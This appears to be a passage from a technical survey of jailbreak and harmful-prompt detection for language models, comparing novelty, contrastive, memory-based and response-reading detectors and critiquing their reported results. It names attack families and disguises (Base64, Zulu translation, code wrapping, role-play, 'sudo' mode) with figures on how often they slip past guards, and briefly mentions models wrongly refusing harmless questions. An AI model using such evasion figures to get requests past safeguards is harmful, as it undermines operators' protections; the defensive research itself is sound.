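The familiarity score ranks garbled prompts as the most suspicious and plain ones as the least. When a random harmful prompt is compared with a random safe one, the harmful prompt has the rarer form 36.9 percent of the time, and the two have the same form 56.8 percent of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.65.

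Ranking the three forms by the ratio gives the same order, so 0.65 is also the highest value any score based on form alone can reach. Flagging every prompt that isn't plain would catch 40 percent of harmful prompts and flag 10 percent of safe ones.

Now suppose all the harmful prompts are plain. Each one is then as rare as 90 percent of the safe prompts and less rare than the other 10 percent, so the AUROC falls to 0.45. The ratio is now 1.1 for plain prompts and 0 for the other two forms. The best score would therefore treat plain prompts as the most suspicious, but its AUROC would be only 0.55.

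To do better, a detector needs information that distinguishes one plain prompt from another, such as what the user is asking for. A richer representation can provide this, but the operator still has to know which differences indicate harm. An unusual topic is an unreliable sign of harm, because a question about a rare houseplant may be more unusual than a request for help with fraud. Contrastive scores partly address this problem by comparing a prompt with both safe and harmful examples.

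### How a test batch can reveal the ratio

T3 gets some of this information from the prompts it is testing. To compute its recall feature, it draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, then measures the share of safe reference prompts inside the ball. In a batch of n prompts, the ball contains roughly k/n of the batch's distribution.

If safe prompts are half as dense there as the batch is, the ball contains about half as much of the safe distribution. Ganguly and colleagues' analysis gives the general result for large batches:

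expected recall at x ≈ (k/n) × p_safe(x) / p_batch(x)

where p_batch is the density that the test batch comes from. In a batch of harmful prompts, recall is therefore an estimate of the inverse of the best possible score. A low value means that harmful prompts are common near x relative to safe ones.

T3 reached 0.97 on AdvBench, while Mahalanobis distance got 0.27. This may well be because the harmful requests lie where safe prompts are common, but other AdvBench requests are even more common there. Mahalanobis distance depends only on the safe prompts, so it would score the requests as familiar.

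The advantage mostly disappears when attacks are rare. Suppose harmful prompts are 50 times as dense as safe ones around some prompt. In a batch made up entirely of harmful prompts, its expected recall is 2 percent of the normal value. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the batch's density there is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 50 = 1.0049

times the safe density. Expected recall is then 99.5 percent of the normal value, a difference far too small to notice in one prompt.

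### When safe data can be enough

Collecting more safe prompts improves the estimate of p_safe, but it doesn't show how harmful prompts are distributed. Suppose two services have identical safe traffic, divided 90, 9 and 1 percent among the three forms. At the first, harmful prompts are divided 60, 30 and 10 percent, and at the second they are all plain. A method that learns only from safe prompts produces the same detector for both, but the best score ranks garbled prompts as the most suspicious at the first service and plain prompts at the second.

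In learning theory, a detection problem is learnable if some method approaches the best possible error as its training data grows, whichever of the allowed OOD distributions it faces. If both of these services are possible, form-based detection from safe prompts alone isn't learnable, because the operator couldn't tell which service it was running even with an unlimited reference set.

The problem becomes learnable if safe and harmful prompts never overlap. With enough reference examples, a detector can learn the whole region where safe prompts occur and flag everything outside it. Ganguly and colleagues prove a version of this for precision, the T3 feature that records whether a prompt lies inside any reference prompt's ball. If a share α of harmful prompts falls where safe prompts never do, the expected precision of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the reference set grows. Precision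 can therefore identify that share, but the remaining harmful prompts fall where safe prompts also occur.

They also prove that when the two distributions overlap completely but have different densities, the average coverage, another T3 feature, is lower for a large harmful batch than for a large safe one. This can distinguish the two batches, but not necessarily classify each prompt. For example, a batch of a thousand prompts split 60, 30 and 10 percent is clearly not a sample of normal traffic, but any one of its 600 plain prompts could have come from normal traffic.

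The overlap also limits detectors that know both distributions exactly. For any rule that flags prompts,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between safe and harmful prompts. At the first service TV is 0.3, so the two error rates add up to at least 70 percent. Flagging all role-play and garbled prompts reaches this limit, with 60 percent missed and 10 percent false alarms. At the second service TV is 0.1 and the limit is 90 percent. The only way to reach it is to flag every plain prompt, which no operator would do.

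A representation that captures meaning as well as form would reduce the overlap, but some would remain because people with different intentions can write the same prompt. "How can I see where this phone has been?" could come from someone who has lost a phone or someone tracking a partner. Any score computed from those words alone is the same for both people, so the operator would need other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation.

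## Adding information about harm

A detector fitted only to safe prompts has no information about how common an input is among harmful prompts. An operator can supply some of this information with examples of harmful prompts, labels for prompts the detector has already flagged, or the first words of the model's response.

### Comparing two distances

The simplest use of harmful examples is to measure a second distance and subtract it:

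score(x) = (distance to benign examples) − (distance to harmful examples)

A high score means that the input lies closer to the harmful examples. Suppose an input is at distance 3 from the benign examples and 2 from the harmful ones. A novelty detector with a threshold of 4 lets it through, but the contrast is 3 − 2 = 1, so a detector that flags any positive score catches it. Here is that input with two others:

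| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to harmful | Novelty detector | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a familiar form | 3 | 2 | Passes it | Flags it |
| Harmless message in a new language | 9 | 11 | Flags it | Passes it |
| New kind of attack | 9 | 11 | Flags it | Passes it |

With ordinary distances, the contrast cannot exceed the distance between the benign and harmful examples it uses, so an input can't get a high score just by being far from everything. This prevents the false alarm on the new language but also lets the new attack through. Adding a novelty score to the total, as MOOD does with a guard model, could catch the attack but might bring back the false alarm.

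### What harmful examples add

Hua and colleagues tested contrastive scores on vision-language models. They began with JailDAM, which is trained only on benign inputs and measures reconstruction error. When they added harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. It still caught about 95 percent of attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95 to 57 percent.

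They then built a version of JailDAM with a second autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. They also developed their own method, Representational Contrastive Scoring, which works on the internal vectors of the model under attack:

1. Find the layer that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, using pairs of prompts that are almost identical in meaning. The best layers were in the middle of the model.
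2. Take the last token's vector at that layer, before the model starts to answer.
3. Train a small network to condense this vector to 256 numbers, keeping inputs from the same dataset together and moving the benign and malicious averages apart.
4. Compute the contrast, using either the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind or the Mahalanobis distance to the closest dataset of each kind.

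The training data contained 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs. These are the results on LLaVA, averaged over 20 training runs for the last two rows:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught (%) | Harmless inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6 | 27.1 |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder | 0.915 | 93.4 | 24.4 |
| Simple classifier on FLAVA vectors | 0.617 | 37.6 | 18.0 |
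| Nearest-neighbour contrast | 0.977 | 94.1 | 10.1 |
| Mahalanobis contrast | 0.986 | 97.2 | 15.2 |

The test is better than most at preventing a detector from relying on the source of an input. More than half of the test inputs come from two collections that each contain both harmless and harmful examples, and one of the attack types never appears in training.

Adding harmful examples clearly improved JailDAM, mostly by helping it catch more attacks. Its false-alarm rate hardly changed, although reducing false alarms was the main reason for adding the examples. The FLAVA classifier also had benign and malicious labels but did little better than chance, so labels are of limited use if the representation doesn't separate the two kinds of input.

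The false-alarm rates remain high for detectors with such good AUROCs. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, the contrastive scores flagged 18 to 25 percent of harmless inputs. The researchers had set the thresholds on data from the training sources, and these apparently did not suit harmless inputs from elsewhere. They suggest that an operator could choose a stricter threshold that flags less than 1 percent of harmless inputs, and they expect the catch rate to stay high because the AUROC is high. However, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds.

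Results also varied between training runs. For the nearest-neighbour contrast, the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. Hua and colleagues suspect this is because the small network has over a million parameters but only 2,000 training examples.

The need for relevant harmful examples was clearest with conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns. The contrastive score failed to detect these conversations when training included none of them, but adding just 5 to 10 made detection nearly perfect on 100 test conversations. The training examples and test conversations came from the same collection, so the detector may have learned that collection's style. Still, the result suggests that a few labeled examples can be enough once someone has noticed a new type of attack.

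The scores need little computation, adding about 4 to 5.5 percent to the time the model takes to process the input.

### A memory of attacks

An operator can also store the representations of past attacks and treat a close match as a warning. Familiarity then becomes the reason for an alarm. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, compare this to the way an immune system recognises a pathogen it has met before. Their detector, MAAG, works as follows:

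1. Take the last token's vector from one layer of the model, and retrieve the most similar vectors from a memory of attacks and benign prompts.
2. Average the retrieved attacks and the retrieved benign prompts separately, and give the new prompt the label of the closer average.
3. Have a language model draft a response, and have a second one judge whether it was right to answer or refuse. The second model also sees the label from the memory.
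4. Store the prompt's vector with the final label, so that it can help to recognise later prompts.

New entries first go into a short-term store that the detector doesn't search. Only novel attacks and high-quality examples move to the permanent memory, which should limit the damage from wrong labels.

Leng and colleagues claim 98 percent accuracy in their abstract. But averaged over six types of attack, MAAG caught about 70 percent of attacks on Llama 2 7B and 93 percent on Mistral 7B, with three other models in between. The main comparison also seems to contain no harmless prompts, because its F1 scores match what MAAG would get with no false alarms, and false alarms are impossible when every input is an attack. Leng and colleagues do report few false alarms in separate tests on mixed collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

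They also measured what each part contributes. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught on Llama 2 7B. DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, Base64 encodes the text as a string of letters and digits, and the last attack translates the request into Zulu.

| Attack | Memory alone | Response check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76 | 93 | 99 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 96 | 98 |
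| PAIR | 72 | 57 | 76 |
| DrAttack | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| Base64 | 0 | 88 | 60 |
| Zulu | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Average | 50.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |

On average, the response check did slightly better without the memory, although Leng and colleagues conclude that both parts are indispensable. The memory helped most with PAIR, whose prompts are readable English. It caught no Base64 attacks by itself, and adding it to the response check reduced the share caught from 88 to 60 percent. This may be because the memory labelled the encoded prompts as benign and the judging model relied on that label.

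MAAG's detection improved over ten rounds of repeated attacks when it could update its memory, and stayed flat otherwise. But the full system handles only about a quarter as many prompts per second as Llama Guard, because it has to write and judge a response.

### Attacks unlike the known ones

The value of a memory depends on how much new attacks resemble old ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related question in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that encodes text instead of writing it, to detect jailbreaks. They sorted the jailbreaks by strategy, removed one strategy at a time from the training data, and measured how many of the removed prompts the classifier missed.

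| Strategy left out of training | Missed (%) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is a superior model | 0 |
| Invoking an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 0 |
| Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken | 4 |
| Asking the model to play a character | 4 |
| Giving moral reasons to break the rules | 8 |

The classifier missed 1.7 percent when the training and test sets were random, so that every strategy could appear in both. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it.

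This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from the last row. They labelled only ten of the moral appeals by hand and used classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80 percent to label the rest. The first three strategies also belong to one family, so removing any one left closely related strategies in the training data. The test therefore shows mostly that a classifier can recognise variations on strategies in its training data.

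Changing the form of the text had a much larger effect in a small test by *AdaptiveGuard*. Llama Guard caught 72 percent of 100 harmful requests written in plain English, but only 50 percent of the same requests when a template assembled them from fragments, 20 percent when code surrounded them, and 12 percent when they were encoded in Base64. A novelty detector is more likely to notice such disguises, which makes it useful for finding new examples to learn from.

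### Learning from flagged prompts

AdaptiveGuard is a guard model that uses novelty in this way. Its developers worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose assistant answers customer questions. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. The guard measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt. If the smaller distance is large, the prompt is classed as OOD, and the system uses it to update the guard.

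With a threshold of 4, an input at distance 9 from the safe average and 11 from the unsafe average would trigger an update, but one at distances 3 and 2 would not, because the guard already has similar examples. The method needs attack data to start with, since its training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to better separate ordinary inputs from OOD ones.

The test set had 1,050 harmful requests, disguised in ten ways, and 954 ordinary prompts. The detector caught about 95 percent of the disguised requests, and about 97 percent of its alarms were correct. That works out to false alarms on roughly 3.5 percent of the ordinary prompts, although the threshold flagged only 1 percent of the training examples.

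AdaptiveGuard uses LoRA for its updates, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It reached its best detection rate on a new type of attack after a median of 2 examples, and the slowest type took 38. The developers also updated a single guard on all ten types in turn, and it caught every test example of each. But they tested each type right after training on it, so the result doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the earlier types at the end.

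### Who labels the flagged prompts

An OOD flag triggers an update directly, with no labelling step. In the experiment, the updates used only flagged prompts that were known to be jailbreaks, so the label "unsafe" was always correct. A live service doesn't have this information about the prompts it flags.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 0.1 percent are harmful. If the detector flags 95 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.5 percent of the harmless ones, it flags 950 harmful and 34,965 harmless prompts. Labelling all of these "unsafe" would mislabel about 97 percent of them. Since the guard can learn some attacks from two examples, a few wrong labels might teach it that a harmless language or file format is unsafe. Labelling a disguised attack "safe" could teach it to let similar attacks through.

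The tests would not reveal a guard that had learned to block every request in a particular format or language. They include harmful requests in Base64 and Zulu but no harmless ones, so a guard that blocked all Zulu text would get a perfect score on the Zulu attacks.

The check on ordinary prompts also gives only limited reassurance. AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 score of about 0.85 on these prompts after the updates. But 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe, so a guard that called everything unsafe would score about 0.80, if F1 is calculated for the unsafe class in the usual way. Updating all of the guard's parameters instead of using LoRA gave an F1 score of 0.80 and caught every attack, which is about how a guard that flagged nearly everything would perform.

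A person should therefore label the flagged prompts before the guard is updated. This is practical because the guard learns quickly, so a reviewer might need to label only a few dozen examples of a new format. The examples should include harmless prompts in the same format, so that the guard has to learn more than the format itself. Reviewers would also need to decode or translate some prompts before judging them.

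### Reading the response

A prompt can be ambiguous even to a careful reader. A question about how to kill a child, for example, could be about violence or about a "child process" in an operating system. The model's response usually shows how it interpreted the prompt, so *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and response together.

The operator doesn't need labelled prompts, only a name for the kind of input to detect, such as "harmful or illegal". The detector then works as follows:

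1. Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the name and 200 that don't, each containing a randomly chosen common word for variety, and a response to each.
2. An encoder turns every prompt and every response into a vector, and joins the two vectors end to end.
3. The detector fits one Gaussian to the pairs that fit the name and another to the pairs that don't.
4. For a new prompt, it compares the two probabilities after each token of the response. It stops when the evidence is strong enough, and accepts the prompt if it is still undecided after 20 tokens.

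Despite its name, PROOD is closer to a classifier than to the OOD detectors that learn only from normal inputs. It uses a ratio of two probabilities and substitutes synthetic examples for real harmful ones.

To estimate the Gaussians from so few examples, Tint keeps only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and the response. Estimating the full covariance matrix gave an F1 score of zero on all three benchmarks.

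PROOD flags a prompt when its estimated probability of fitting the name reaches 99 percent, meaning the pair is 99 times as likely under the first Gaussian as under the second. That estimate treats harmful and harmless prompts as equally common. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same ratio gives a probability of about 9 percent, even if both Gaussians are accurate, so a public service would need a much stricter threshold.

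On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934 and an AUROC of 0.979. The closest competing detector, COOD, had an F1 score of 0.871, but some of the competitors' reported figures are inconsistent. COOD has a reported AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR95 of 7.8 percent. A detector that catches 95 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 7.8 percent must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.876, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The harmless prompts also came from a separate instruction dataset, so the source of a prompt reveals its label.

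OR-Bench is a more informative test because its safe prompts sound dangerous. PROOD's average F1 score across the categories was 0.927, compared with 0.911 for GPT-4 classifying the prompts itself. Tint attributes PROOD's success partly to responses being clearer than prompts. This makes sense, but none of the experiments removes only the response, so they don't show how much the response contributes.

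Reading the response can also introduce errors. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question, its answer may resemble a refusal of a harmful one, and PROOD could repeat the mistake. A harmful answer that opens with 20 harmless-looking tokens may pass by default. The method also works only if the operator can name the harm in advance.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Harmful examples can cause more false alarms if the detector learns to react to their vocabulary. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods uses many of the same words as a thief. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed their detector, MTK, to let harmless questions like the shopkeeper's through.

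MTK stores 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. A quarter of the benign prompts contain alarming words. At every layer of the model, MTK ranks all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. If the ten nearest prompts overall are benign, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any benign one, the ten benign prompts rank 21st to 30th at best, so the average is at least 25.5.

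This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, is then fitted to the lists of numbers from benign prompts and flags any prompt whose list differs. Zhang and colleagues found that benign prompts tend to stay near other benign prompts throughout the model, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards benign ones in later layers, sometimes going back and forth.

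The isolation forest trains only on benign prompts, but MTK still needs the stored harmful prompts. Without them, the ten nearest benign prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10, and every input would score 5.5 at every layer. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, and the harmful requests are available in public collections.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, then tested it on GCG jailbreaks and on harmless prompts with alarming words. They also tried adding harmless prompts of this kind to the other detectors' training data. SelfDefend uses a language model to judge the prompt, SmoothLLM makes small changes to the prompt and compares the outputs, and SaP uses the model's internal vectors. All the figures are percentages:

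| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, with added examples | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99 | 55 | 99 | 26 |
| SmoothLLM | 95 | 4 | 81 | 2 |
| SaP | 73 | 3 | 41 | 1 |
| MTK | 95 | 2 | – | – |

The added examples reduced false alarms, but SmoothLLM and SaP then caught fewer jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that MTK's advantage comes from its representation and not only from its data. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't include MTK without its own stored examples of alarming but harmless prompts. MTK also flagged only slightly fewer such prompts than the original SmoothLLM, 2 percent compared with 4.

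In other tests, MTK also held up better than several other detectors against attackers who knew how it worked. But accepting harmless prompts that contain alarming words doesn't prevent all false alarms. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test, MTK flagged well over the intended 5 percent of harmless prompts from real users.

### Choosing a signal

The best choice depends on what the operator can collect and on whether a flag blocks the request or only triggers a second check. Novelty scores are better suited to triggering a check than to blocking.

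An operator without labelled attacks of its own can use public collections of harmful requests. Access to activations, the model's internal vectors, gives the operator considerably more methods to choose from. With only text and labelled attacks, a fine-tuned classifier seems better than a contrast between general-purpose encoder vectors, given how poorly the FLAVA classifier did.

No study has compared all these methods on the same traffic, so the table gives starting points. Any method in the last column needs a threshold set on recent real prompts and should block requests only if it still catches enough attacks at that threshold.

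| Labelled attacks | Access | If a flag triggers a second check | If a flag blocks the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | Nearest-neighbour distance from an encoder, with perplexity over a short window | An existing guard model, or PROOD if the harm is easy to name |
| None | Activations | A guard model with Mahalanobis distance added | MTK with public harmful requests, or an existing guard model |
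| Some | Text only | A fine-tuned classifier, with an encoder distance to catch new formats | A fine-tuned classifier |
| Some | Activations | A contrastive score, with a separate novelty score | A contrastive score |
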